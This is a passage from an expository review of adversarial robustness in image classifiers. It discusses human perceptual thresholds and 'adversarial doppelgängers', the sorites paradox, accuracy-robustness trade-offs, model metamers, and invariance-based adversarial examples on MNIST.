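Kamao and colleagues also measured how far the altered images at each viewer's threshold were from the originals. These images were all about equally noticeable, but changes to the early layer were much larger than changes to the late one by LPIPS, DISTS, SSIM and plain contrast. They interpret this as a mismatch between human vision and the early layers of the network. No single LPIPS bound would have fitted these viewers, because a bound loose enough to include the unnoticed early-layer changes would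 also have allowed late-layer changes that people could see.

This conflicts with the same-different study by Laidlaw and colleagues, where LPIPS gave similar distances to attacks that were about equally visible. The viewing conditions may account for some of the difference, since Laidlaw's participants could look straight at each image for a full second and LPIPS wasn't designed for peripheral vision. But Kamao and colleagues also chose directions that separate levels of visual processing, which is a harder test than comparing the average visibility of seven attacks.

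MAME has not yet mapped the neighbourhood of any one photograph. To stop people from memorising the pictures, Kamao and colleagues drew them from a pool of 614, so each threshold is an average over many photographs. They also tested only eighteen directions, which is very few for an image with tens of thousands of pixel values, and they accept that these directions don't cover the whole space. They did not test combinations of directions or check whether any classifier changed its label.

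The method could be adapted to do that, because it works with any direction along which a program can generate images within two or three seconds. A researcher could move a photograph in the direction an attack pushes it, find the point where a viewer starts to notice the change, and compare it with the point where the classifier changes its label. If the label changes first, the original and the relabelled image are adversarial doppelgängers for that viewer at the chosen detection rate.

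Measuring thresholds this way takes too long for training. Each threshold took 25 trials of six to eight seconds, or about three minutes of one person's time. Measuring a single direction for each of 50,000 training photographs would take roughly 2,400 hours for just one round of attacks. Three minutes per photograph is practical for testing a finished classifier on a few hundred photographs.

### Three definitions compared

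The striped wall and the shifted fence show that norm bounds err in both directions, as do LPIPS bounds. Both kinds of bound allow some images that people can distinguish from the original and exclude some that people can't. Jordan and colleagues recognized only the second error in norm bounds, and held that adding a little noise always gives an image that people can't distinguish from the original. Doppelgängers avoid both errors by definition, provided that the right viewers make the judgements under the right conditions.

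| | Norm bound | LPIPS bound | Doppelgängers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Two images and a limit ε | A trained network and a limit ε | Human judgements of each pair, with fixed viewing conditions and a detection rate |
| Use in attacks and training | Fast, with gradients | Slower, with gradients | No gradients |
| What it admits wrongly | Faint stripes on a plain wall, or a 3 turned into an 8 | Visible changes to which the network barely responds | Differences that viewers missed through haste or inattention, including some that change the correct label |
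| What it misses | A one-pixel shift, or fresh television static | Pairs that look the same to people but produce different activations | Visible changes that leave the correct label alone, such as a sticker on a photograph of a bird |

A norm bound can miss a large part of a neighbourhood. For a lamp of brightness 100 and k = 0.1, d(x) runs from about 91 to 110. A guarantee that the classifier's label stays the same within 1 unit of 100 covers about a tenth of that range. Kamberov argues on these grounds that certifying robustness within a norm cannot prevent adversarial doppelgängers. A large enough radius would cover this neighbourhood, but a neighbourhood can also consist of separate pieces. Kamberov cites evidence that people see infrared light just above 1,040 nanometres as the colour of light at about half its wavelength. Light at 1,060 nanometres might then match green light at 530.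 A ball around 530 wide enough to include 1,060 would also include every visible colour.

Testers can combine the definitions by searching within a norm or LPIPS bound, then having people discard every pair they can tell apart. This removes visible changes that the bound allows. To find indistinguishable pairs outside the bound, testers could replace one sample of texture with another or shift the whole image by a pixel.

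## When a classifier can avoid doppelgänger errors

A regular classifier never gives different labels to two inputs that a person cannot tell apart. A classifier that gives every input the same label is regular but useless. Whether a regular classifier can use two or more labels depends on whether a series of unnoticeable steps can lead from one class to another.

### Why a chain must break somewhere

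Suppose a row of nine lamps rises in brightness from 1 to 2, with each lamp about 9% brighter than the one before. If people overlook differences of less than 10%, a viewer can't tell any lamp from the next. If a classifier labels the first lamp "dim" and the last "bright", the label must change somewhere along the row. The two neighbouring lamps where it changes are adversarial doppelgängers, because they look the same but have different labels.

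Kamberov proves the same result for any classifier and any finite chain of inputs, not just lamps, in which each input is indiscriminable from the next and the two ends have different labels. The proof also gives a way to find two neighbouring inputs with different labels, which is to label each input in turn until the label changes. A quicker method for long chains is to label the middle input, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. This finds a pair in a chain of 1,000 steps after about ten labels.

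A regular classifier must therefore give the same label to everything that such chains connect, so each elementary set gets a single label. If the classifier uses m labels, there must be at least m elementary sets. Conversely, if there are at least m elementary sets, a regular classifier can use m labels by giving m − 1 of the sets a different label each and all the others the last label. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if some regular classifier uses all of the problem's labels.

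Suppose a shop's lamps all have brightnesses from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4. Chains connect all the lamps within each range, but none crosses the gap, because 3 is 50% brighter than 2. The lamps therefore form two elementary sets, and a regular classifier can separate "dim" from "bright" only at the gap. Adding a "medium" label would force it to split one of the ranges and create doppelgängers. If lamps filled the gap, they would all form one elementary set, and no classifier with two labels could be regular, however it was trained.

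### The sorites paradox

The chain argument is related to the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC. In the original version, adding a single grain of wheat never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap. Graff's row of colour patches is another version.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, prove that the sorites paradox needs three assumptions that cannot all be true. The first is that the labelling system, whether a person or a machine, always responds to a given input in the same way. The second is that the system is tolerant, meaning that it gives the same response to inputs that are close enough. The third is that finite chains of close inputs connect some inputs that get different responses.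 An ordinary image classifier satisfies the first assumption, because it computes the same label for an input every time. If "close" means indiscriminable, a regular classifier is tolerant, and no finite chain of close inputs can connect inputs that it labels differently.

People often violate the first assumption. Someone may call the same lamp dim in the morning and bright in the afternoon. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest that an input determines only the probability of each response. They compare this to a big, rusty balance that is close to tipping. It seems absurd that one extra atom could tip it, but much less absurd that the atom could very slightly raise the probability that it tips.

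The same point raises a doubt about whether chains of indiscriminable inputs exist. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. Luce thought it evident that a drinker would be indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefer the first to the last. Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, reply that a drinker will sometimes call even two identical cups different, so researchers have to calculate matches from response rates. By one standard definition, a stimulus matches the level that people judge to be greater than it exactly half the time. If that rate rises steadily with the level, each stimulus has only one match, so a series of matches can't lead from one end of a row to the other. Dzhafarov and Perry also asked participants to adjust one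 stimulus until it looked the same as another, and found no evidence of such chains. They add that Luce adopted a similar view of matching in later work.

This definition is too strict for testing classifiers, because it counts two lamps as not matching even if a viewer picks the brighter one only 51% of the time. With a cut-off such as 75% correct, there can again be chains in which each lamp matches the next but the first and last don't match. Any such cut-off is arbitrary, as Dzhafarov and Perry object, but a tester can choose one to suit the purpose of the test and report it.

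### Whether photographs connect cats to dogs

Kamberov's numerical examples all concern a single quantity such as brightness. He doesn't test morphs between photographs or estimate how many elementary sets photographs form.

If every possible grid of pixel values counts as an input, only a classifier that gives every image the same label can avoid doppelgänger errors. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a cat can be turned into a photograph of a dog by changing one of its 150,528 values by one level at a time. This takes at most 150,528 × 255 steps, or about 38 million, and nobody could see any single step. Any two images of that size can be connected this way. If a classifier gives them different labels, the label must change at some step, and the images just before and after that step are adversarial doppelgängers.

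Many of the images along the way would look like double exposures, which rarely occur in practice. But allowing only photographs of real scenes doesn't separate cats from dogs either. Someone could photograph a cat at short intervals as night falls, until the frame is completely black, and do the same with a dog. Each photograph looks just like the one before, and both series end in the same black frame. Thickening fog or increasing distance would work too.

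These chains pass through photographs in which nobody can see an animal. Suppose instead that the inputs are only photographs that a given viewer confidently labels cat or dog. No photograph labeled cat can be indiscriminable from one labeled dog, because a viewer who can't tell two photographs apart will see the same animal in both. A classifier that copies the viewer's labels is then regular. A morph from a cat to a dog would have to leave this set in the middle, where the viewer is unsure. So whether the problem is well defined depends more on which images count as inputs than on the classes themselves.

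### Is every sharp boundary a fault?

An obvious objection to Kamberov's definition is that it counts unavoidable results as errors. Any rule that divides a smooth range of lamps into dim and bright must draw a line somewhere, and lamps just on either side of it will look the same.

How serious this is depends partly on one's view of vague words. On the epistemic view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Timothy Williamson among others, "bright" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. A classifier that draws the line elsewhere is then wrong about the lamps in between, though no one could show which ones. Diana Raffman holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places. For example, a competent speaker going down a list of ballerinas' ages could stop saying "old" at 33 or at 32. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also consider the choice arbitrary and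 say it cannot be right or wrong. On either of the last two views, a classifier that draws its line among the borderline cases makes no mistake, even though it has doppelgängers there.

Kamberov accepts the consequence and attributes it to the problem, which is "not well defined". This is consistent, but every classifier for such a problem is irregular, so a classifier's irregularity is little guide to its quality. A more informative question is how often inputs fall near a boundary and whether those inputs are clear cases. If two photographs look the same and both plainly show a cat, labelling one of them "lorry" is a mistake on any view of vagueness.

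In Kamberov's pair of cat pictures, both labels may be correct, because "Persian" is a breed and "tabby" is a coat pattern, and a Persian cat can have a tabby coat. But there is no good reason to give different labels to two pictures that look the same.

Letting the classifier abstain doesn't, strictly speaking, avoid doppelgänger errors, because "unsure" is a third label with a boundary at each end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for theories that add a category of borderline cases, since there is no more reason to expect two sharp boundaries than one. Kamberov also warns against adding a label for unseen data, because it creates doppelgängers if the training data include only part of an elementary set and the classifier marks the rest as unseen.

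Abstaining can still prevent the worst disagreements. Suppose a classifier labels lamps below 1 "dim" and lamps from 1.1 upwards "bright", and abstains in between. Any lamp that looks the same as one below 1 is itself below 1.1, so no "dim" lamp has a "bright" doppelgänger. The classifier may still label one lamp and abstain on its doppelgänger, but that will often do less harm. The drawback is that it gives no answer for lamps in the middle range, and for photographs nobody knows how wide that range would have to be.

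Graded labels are another option. Suppose a classifier reports a probability that each lamp is bright, rising from 0 at a brightness of 1 to 100% at 2. The shortest chain between these has eight steps, so at least one step must change the probability by 12.5 percentage points or more. Spreading the change evenly would limit every step to 12.5 points, or to less than 0.4 points on a chain of 255 steps. One could therefore reasonably require that a classifier's probabilities differ only slightly between doppelgängers. This helps only if whoever uses the output can act on a probability, because a system that does one thing above 50% and another below it has a sharp boundary again.

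### What high or low accuracy implies

For well-defined problems, Kamberov proves two results about accuracy. They assume that the correct labels are themselves regular, so that any two indiscriminable inputs have the same correct label. They also assume that each input's neighbourhood has some probability of occurring, written μ(d(x)). Let C(x) be the set of all inputs in the same class as x, and let K be the largest ratio of a class's probability to that of a neighbourhood within it:

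$$K=\sup_x\frac{\mu(C(x))}{\mu(d(x))}$$

A class's recall is the share of its inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose every class has a recall above 1 − 1/K, and consider an input x that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier gave every doppelgänger of x the same wrong label, it would get the whole neighbourhood of x wrong. That neighbourhood makes up at least 1/K of the class, so recall could be at most 1 − 1/K, which contradicts the assumption. The classifier must therefore give at least one doppelgänger of x a different label. Every error is then an adversarial doppelgänger, and Kamberov calls such a classifier hypersensitive.

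The other result covers the opposite case, where recall is below 1/K for every class. Consider an input that the classifier gets right. If the classifier also labeled all of that input's doppelgängers correctly, they alone would bring recall up to at least 1/K. So it must mislabel some of them, and an attacker who can find them can attack every correctly classified input.

Suppose there are two classes, each with a probability of 0.5. The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the smallest neighbourhood:

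| Smallest neighbourhood | K | Every error is a doppelgänger if recall is above | Every correct input can be attacked if recall is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 98% | 2% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 500 million | 99.9999998% | 0.0000002% |

Good classifiers can reach 98% recall on easy problems. The threshold in the second row allows one error in 500 million inputs, and no real classifier is known to meet it. Checking whether one did would be impractical, because testers would need about 1.5 billion inputs from a class without an error to be 95% confident that recall was high enough. The second row is also more realistic for photographs, since a random photograph is very unlikely to look exactly like a particular one. The low threshold has little practical importance in either row, because a coin toss would have a recall of 50%.

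Both results also require a positive lower bound on the neighbourhood probabilities. Without one, K is infinite and no recall below 100% is high enough. If every 8-bit image of a given size had some chance of occurring, such a bound would exist because there are finitely many of these images, but it would be far too small to be useful.

In a hypersensitive classifier, accuracy does not conflict with resistance to doppelgänger attacks. Kamberov says that such a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors. Correcting an error also never creates a new adversarial doppelgänger. Changing the label of x could make another input adversarial only if that input is a doppelgänger of x that shared its wrong label. But that input was also misclassified, and every misclassified input in a hypersensitive classifier is already an adversarial doppelgänger.

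### How many inputs an attacker can reach

Most classifiers fall between the two thresholds, and for these it is useful to ask how many inputs have a doppelgänger with a different label. Kamberov calls the set of these inputs the region of conceptual ambiguity. An attack replaces each input with one of its doppelgängers, and its fooling rate is the probability that the label changes. This rate can't exceed the probability that an input falls in the region.

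Kamberov's Example 11 gives a case that is easy to calculate. Inputs are positive numbers, and the probability of a value below x is erf(x), the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. A viewer can't tell two values apart if the larger is less than w times the smaller. The classifier gives one label to values below ε and another to the rest, so the ambiguous values lie between ε/w and εw. For w = 1.1 and a boundary at 1, the limit on the fooling rate is

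$$\mathrm{erf}(1.1)-\mathrm{erf}(1/1.1)\approx 0.880-0.801=0.079$$

No attack can succeed on more than about 7.9% of inputs. If viewers could detect smaller differences and w were 1.01, the limit would be about 0.8%.

A classifier can therefore be irregular and still be safe in practice. If the lamp shop's classifier has its boundary at 2.5, lamps between about 2.27 and 2.75 would be ambiguous, but the shop sells none in that range, so the fooling rate is zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness* (2016) makes a related distinction. It defines boundary points as pairs of inputs that are close together but get different labels, and separates the case where such pairs have zero probability from the case where their probability is above zero.

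Conceptual entropy measures how mixed the labels are around a single input. If p_j(x) is the share of x's neighbourhood, by probability, that has label j, the entropy is

$$H(x)=-\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$$

The entropy is zero if the whole neighbourhood has one label. In Example 11, about 22% of the neighbourhood of 0.95 lies above the boundary, which gives an entropy of 0.52 with natural logarithms. It is highest where the two labels are equally likely. The supplement gives this maximum as 1/2, but the formula gives log 2, which is about 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2.

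Low entropy doesn't imply safety. Suppose indiscriminability is transitive, so that each neighbourhood is a complete elementary set, and a classifier mislabels 1% of every neighbourhood. The classifier is 99% accurate and the entropy is only 0.056 everywhere, but every input has a doppelgänger with another label, so an attacker who could find them would have a fooling rate of 100%. Entropy reflects how much labels vary when doppelgängers are picked at random, but an attacker looks for the worst one.

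### Training that adds doppelgänger errors

More accurate classifiers can have more doppelgänger errors. In Kamberov's Example 9, inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1/2. Negative numbers belong to one class, and zero and positive numbers belong to the other. Viewers compare values on the same side of zero by ratio, as in Example 11, and can always tell a negative number from a positive one. The problem is well defined, and the regular classifier separates the classes at zero.

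Suppose a classifier draws its line at a positive number ε instead. It then mislabels everything from 0 up to ε. Of these errors, only those above ε/w have a doppelgänger on the correct side of the line. Adversarial training on those inputs can at best move the line down to ε/w, and the next round can move it down by the same factor again. With w = 1.1, the results at several positions of the line are as follows:

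| Position of the line | Accuracy | Errors that are doppelgängers, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.74 | 64.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 97.2% | 0.3% |

Each round improves accuracy. Until the line reaches about 0.74, each round also increases the number of doppelgänger errors, because the line is moving from a region with few inputs into one with many. After that, doppelgänger errors decrease, because the band of affected values narrows faster than inputs become more common.

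This example also shows why the result about hypersensitive classifiers needs the bound on neighbourhood probabilities. Neighbourhoods near zero become arbitrarily improbable, so the result doesn't apply. Even when the classifier is almost perfect, only about one error in eleven is an adversarial doppelgänger. The other errors lie so close to zero that all their doppelgängers have the same wrong label.

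### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Many researchers believe that making a classifier more robust also makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats this trade-off as a basic constraint on defences.

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class most of the time, and many weak features that are almost pure noise. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. The average of the weak features then indicates the correct class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.06 can make them look exactly like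 those of the other class. A classifier that relies on them will then almost always be wrong, while one that uses only the strong feature will still be 95% accurate. In this example, any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This limit applies to every classifier, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the result as one about linear classifiers.

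The result doesn't contradict Kamberov's, because the two start from opposite assumptions. If people can't see a shift of 0.06 in the weak features, then some inputs look the same to them but almost certainly belong to different classes. Kamberov's accuracy results rule this out by assuming that indiscriminable inputs have the same correct label. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the task. Two photographs that look the same will both show a cat or both show a dog, but two medical scans that look the same to a doctor might come from a healthy patient and a sick one.

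Comparing particular classifiers gives weaker evidence for the trade-off. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019) has an example with two bell curves in which the more accurate of two classifiers does worse under both of the attacks considered. This shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness, but it doesn't rule out a third classifier that does better on both measures.

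In 2020, Yang and colleagues replied that accuracy and robustness are compatible when the classes are well separated, and found that the classes in standard image datasets are farther apart than the usual norm bounds require. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are more than 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the class of the nearest correctly labelled input. If an attacker moves a cat photograph by at most r, it is still within r of a cat, and it is more than r from every dog, because otherwise the original would have been within 2r of one. The classifier therefore still labels it "cat". The gap between classes prevents errors in the same way as the gap in the lamp shop's range, except that it is measured by a norm.

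Separation between classes isn't guaranteed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that for some distributions of data, any boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it, because the classifier in Yang and colleagues' argument needs the distance to every possible cat and dog, and a real training set contains only some of them. A trained network's confidence doesn't show whether it is robust. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) shows that a network can label an input correctly by a very large margin and still be unstable near that input.

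Another explanation, which Morris and colleagues credit to Nakkiran, is that the classifiers are too simple. Nakkiran found a severe trade-off among linear classifiers for one problem. Morris and colleagues instead studied classifiers that can divide the inputs in any way. They compared the most accurate classifier with one that makes the fewest errors under attacks of size ε, and bounded the distance between the regions the two assign to the same class. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary has corners.

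Earlier work by two of the same researchers gave a limit proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values and an ε of 0.01, that factor is 0.99997, so the limit barely shrinks as attacks get weaker. The new factor is 0.1 with corners and 0.01 without.

The theorem is good evidence that robustness doesn't inherently require a very different boundary, at least when attacks are small and the two classes are clearly distinguishable away from the boundary. It is much weaker evidence about what training can achieve, because with a finite training set the proof needs roughly ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. If C is 2 and ε is 0.1, that is 10²⁰ examples for inputs with only ten dimensions. The theorem also measures attacks by a norm, so it doesn't cover doppelgängers that are far apart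 in pixel values.

In practice, the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy varies between datasets. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of several adversarially trained networks with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class. On CIFAR-10, all four networks became more robust and lost between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, all three networks became slightly more robust, and two of them lost no ordinary accuracy.

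## Inputs that a model treats as the same and people see as different

A classifier that gives every image the same label never makes a doppelgänger error, but it treats a cat and a lorry as the same. No change to an image can alter its label, even when the correct label changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that resistance to small changes is not enough. Real networks also treat different things as the same, though less severely. Researchers look for these errors by making model metamers, which produce the same activations in the network as a reference image but may look like anything to people. They also make small edits that change what people see while the network's label stays the same.

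### How to make a model metamer

Feather and colleagues start by passing a photograph through a network and recording the activations A at one stage. They then pass an image of white noise through the same network, record its activations A′ at that stage, and calculate the error:

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert_2}{\lVert A\rVert_2}$$

If the photograph's activations are (3, 4) and the noise image's are (3.03, 3.96), the difference has length 0.05 and the error is 0.05/5, or 1%. Gradient descent reduces this error by changing the noise image's pixels, while the network's settings stay fixed. After many steps, the two images produce nearly the same activations.

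Each stage of these networks takes only the previous stage's output as input, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage and get the same label. They may still differ at earlier stages, so metamers made from a late stage can differ more from the photograph than those made from an early one.

Feather and colleagues started from noise because it doesn't favour any class of object. They left out the smoothness rules that often make generated images look more natural, because these would hide the differences they wanted to find. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random training images' activations match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

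### Why the test asks people to recognise the image

The classical test of a metamer is whether people can tell it from the original. Feather and colleagues thought this test too strict for a network trained only to name objects. People can use any information in their visual system to spot a difference, such as the exact position of a shadow, but a network doesn't need such details to name objects and may discard them. It could therefore match human object recognition perfectly and still fail the classical test.

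They therefore asked people what each metamer showed. If a network discards only what people ignore when naming objects, people should give a metamer the same name as the photograph. A metamer that nobody can recognise fails both tests, because people could easily tell it apart from the photograph.

Participants saw an image followed by a burst of noise, then clicked on one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The first experiment had 22 participants and tested five networks trained on ImageNet. The second had 21 participants and tested five networks, including two versions of CLIP, trained on larger collections. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. Their wrong answers had no reliable pattern, and many of the late metamers looked like noise.

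Training method did not explain the result. Four networks trained without labels failed in much the same way, as did two trained on pictures with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Two speech-recognition networks had the same problem with sound. People asked to pick the spoken word from 793 options could seldom do so for late-stage metamers, which sounded like noise.

### Adversarial training helps, but robustness doesn't predict how much

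Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in all five of the image networks that Feather and colleagues first tried it on. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. A choice among 16 categories also overstates how recognisable they are, because a faint outline can be enough to pick "bird" over "bottle".

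If robustness itself caused the improvement, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated (0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6 could give this result, so it is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

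A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more convincing. One blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. They resisted adversarial attacks about equally well, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often than the other network's.

A network can have one of these properties without the other because they concern different sets of images. A network resists adversarial metamers of a photograph if it gives the photograph's label to every image that people can't distinguish from the photograph. It passes the metamer test if people see the photograph's class in every image that the network treats as the same as the photograph. The constant classifier has the first property but fails the metamer test. A "network" that outputs its input has no metamers except exact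 copies, so it passes the metamer test without recognising anything. Feather and colleagues give this as a reason not to use the metamer test alone.

### The starting image matters

Starting from noise partly explains why so many metamers look like noise. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) ran a similar search starting from a photograph of a different class from the target. For example, to match a fish, the search might start from a dog and change it until its activations near the end of the network were close to the fish's. With standard networks, the result looked almost exactly like the starting photograph, but with adversarially trained networks it had visible parts of the target, such as fins.

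For a standard network, one altered image can therefore show both kinds of disagreement. People see hardly any difference between the altered image and the starting image of a dog, but the network responds to the two very differently. The network also responds to the altered image in nearly the same way as to the image of a fish, though people see a dog in one and a fish in the other. Klabunde and colleagues judged the likeness by eye, so a same-different experiment would be needed to confirm that such pairs are adversarial metamers.

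Much of the noise in a metamer may be left over from the starting point, so its noisy appearance is weak evidence of what the network responds to. This doesn't undermine the experiments of Feather and colleagues, because if a network discarded only what people ignore, its metamers would be recognisable from any starting point.

### Whether a network's matches are transitive

Kamberov's claim that matching is transitive for networks holds if two images match only when their activations are exactly equal. A network must also give two such images the same label, so every network is a regular classifier under this definition of matching.

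Exact matches do exist. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first binarises its input, turning every pixel value below 0.5 to black and every other value to white. Any images that become identical at this step match exactly, even if a person sees a 1 in one of them and a 4 in another. Exact matches are also likely in ordinary networks, because these networks have far fewer outputs than inputs. If a network turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores, holding all the scores fixed would typically still leave about 149,528 independent directions in which the image could change.

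Searches for metamers have to allow some error, however. Suppose a stage has a single activation and the error limit is 10%. Activations of 1 and 1.08 match, and so do 1.08 and 1.16, but 1 and 1.16 don't. These are the same numbers as for the three lamps, because a limit on relative error works much like Weber's law. The rule also isn't symmetric. An activation of 0.905 is within the limit when the reference is 1 (9.5% error), but 1 is outside it when the reference is 0.905 (10.5% error).

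As with the lamps, a chain of inputs in which each matches the next can then start with one label and end with another, so some matching pairs have different labels. Feather and colleagues don't count these pairs as metamers because they also require the labels to be the same. The contrast between people and networks therefore depends more on the standard for matching than on the kind of observer.

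### Metamers shared by several networks

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks failed on much the same metamers as people did, with a correlation of 0.86 across 219 stages of the image networks. This suggests that each standard network ignores some differences that affect both people and other networks. People might have similar individual blind spots, but finding them the same way would require access to a person's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

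If the blind spots differ between networks, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They adjusted each image over 40,000 steps, switching to the next network in the group every ten steps. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even from late stages. On average, other networks labelled the late-stage metamers correctly about 42% of the time, compared with under 20% in most previous experiments. Groups of adversarially trained transformers, a newer type of network, produced natural-looking images that other networks often mislabelled.

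Lukas and colleagues took these scores from other networks instead of running an experiment on people. The correlation of 0.86 gives some support for this substitute, but it comes from metamers that each matched a single network. An image made to match four convolutional networks may also score well with other convolutional networks because they all share quirks that people lack. The natural-looking images that networks often mislabelled suggest that human and network judgements can differ here.

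Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, 2026) measured how far metamers carry over between types of network. They fitted each of 80 networks, from 15 families, to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They then made 9,000 images, each designed to preserve the predicted brain responses of every model in one family. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated images, the error was 0.09 for models in the same family and 0.41 for models in other families.

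Metamers made for the VGG family preserved other families' predicted brain responses fairly well, but VGG's own predictions changed a lot in response to other families' metamers. The MobileNet family showed the opposite pattern. A test that uses one network to check another's metamers can therefore give a different result when the two swap roles. Ono and colleagues studied only these predictions and made no claim about what people would see in the images.

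### Searching without gradients

Gradient descent requires access to a network's internals, which researchers don't have for a brain or for many commercial systems. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used an evolutionary search instead. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one stage of a network, while keeping the response of a later unit, such as the output for "cup", close to its original level. It tests a batch of images, keeps the most successful ones and varies them.

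These images are only loosely related to metamers, because they preserve one unit's response instead of a whole stage's, and only roughly. In one test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the response fell by 34% on average, although the images were farther from the reference in pixel values than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other.

Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. This advantage shrank when the search maximised differences at deeper stages, because people then recognised the adversarially trained network's images less often and the standard network's more often. An adversarially trained network may therefore be insensitive both to changes in brightness that people ignore and to changes in an object's form that matter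 to people.

This result may not apply to adversarial training in general. The network in the human experiment was trained on attacks with an L2 bound. When the training used an L-infinity bound, other networks' recognition of the images stayed high or even rose with depth, but Tausani and colleagues did not test these images on people. The search also built its images with a generator trained on natural pictures, which made noise-like results less likely. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided that kind of help, so the recognition rates of the two studies aren't directly comparable.

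### Small edits that should change the label

Metamers can be very far from the original photograph. Invariance-based adversarial examples test whether a network also ignores small changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define one as an input x* that meets three conditions for a correctly classified input x:

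$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x),\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here f is the classifier and O(x) is the label people give x. People must also be able to give x* some label, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. The norm bound rules out a trivial attack. Without it, any 3 that the classifier mislabels as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every correctly labelled 8.

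A classifier can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack, as an example from Jacobsen and colleagues shows. Each point in their example has 500 coordinates and lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The classifier labels a point by its distance from the centre, but ignores ten of the coordinates when measuring that distance. It still labels almost every random point correctly. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, and the label stays the same. A change of length about 0.7 is typically enough. The attacker can also increase the ignored coordinates of a point on the outer sphere and shrink the others, so that the point stays on that sphere but the classifier now labels it "inner". Testing against only one kind of attack would make one of the two classes look safe.

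To create invariance-based examples from MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then made the test digit more like that image. In the L0 version, which limits the number of changed pixels, they grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and applied only some of the clusters. This could turn an 8 into a 3 by erasing part of its left side. Successful L0 examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

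Forty people labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and the L-infinity attack on 21 with a bound of 0.3 and 37 with a bound of 0.4. Hand editing had a success rate of 88% at the larger bound.

The table shows how often several networks agreed with people on digits whose human label had changed. ABS is a defence that models what each digit looks like, and Binary-ABS is a version that first makes every pixel black or white.

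| Network | Few pixels changed (L0) | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
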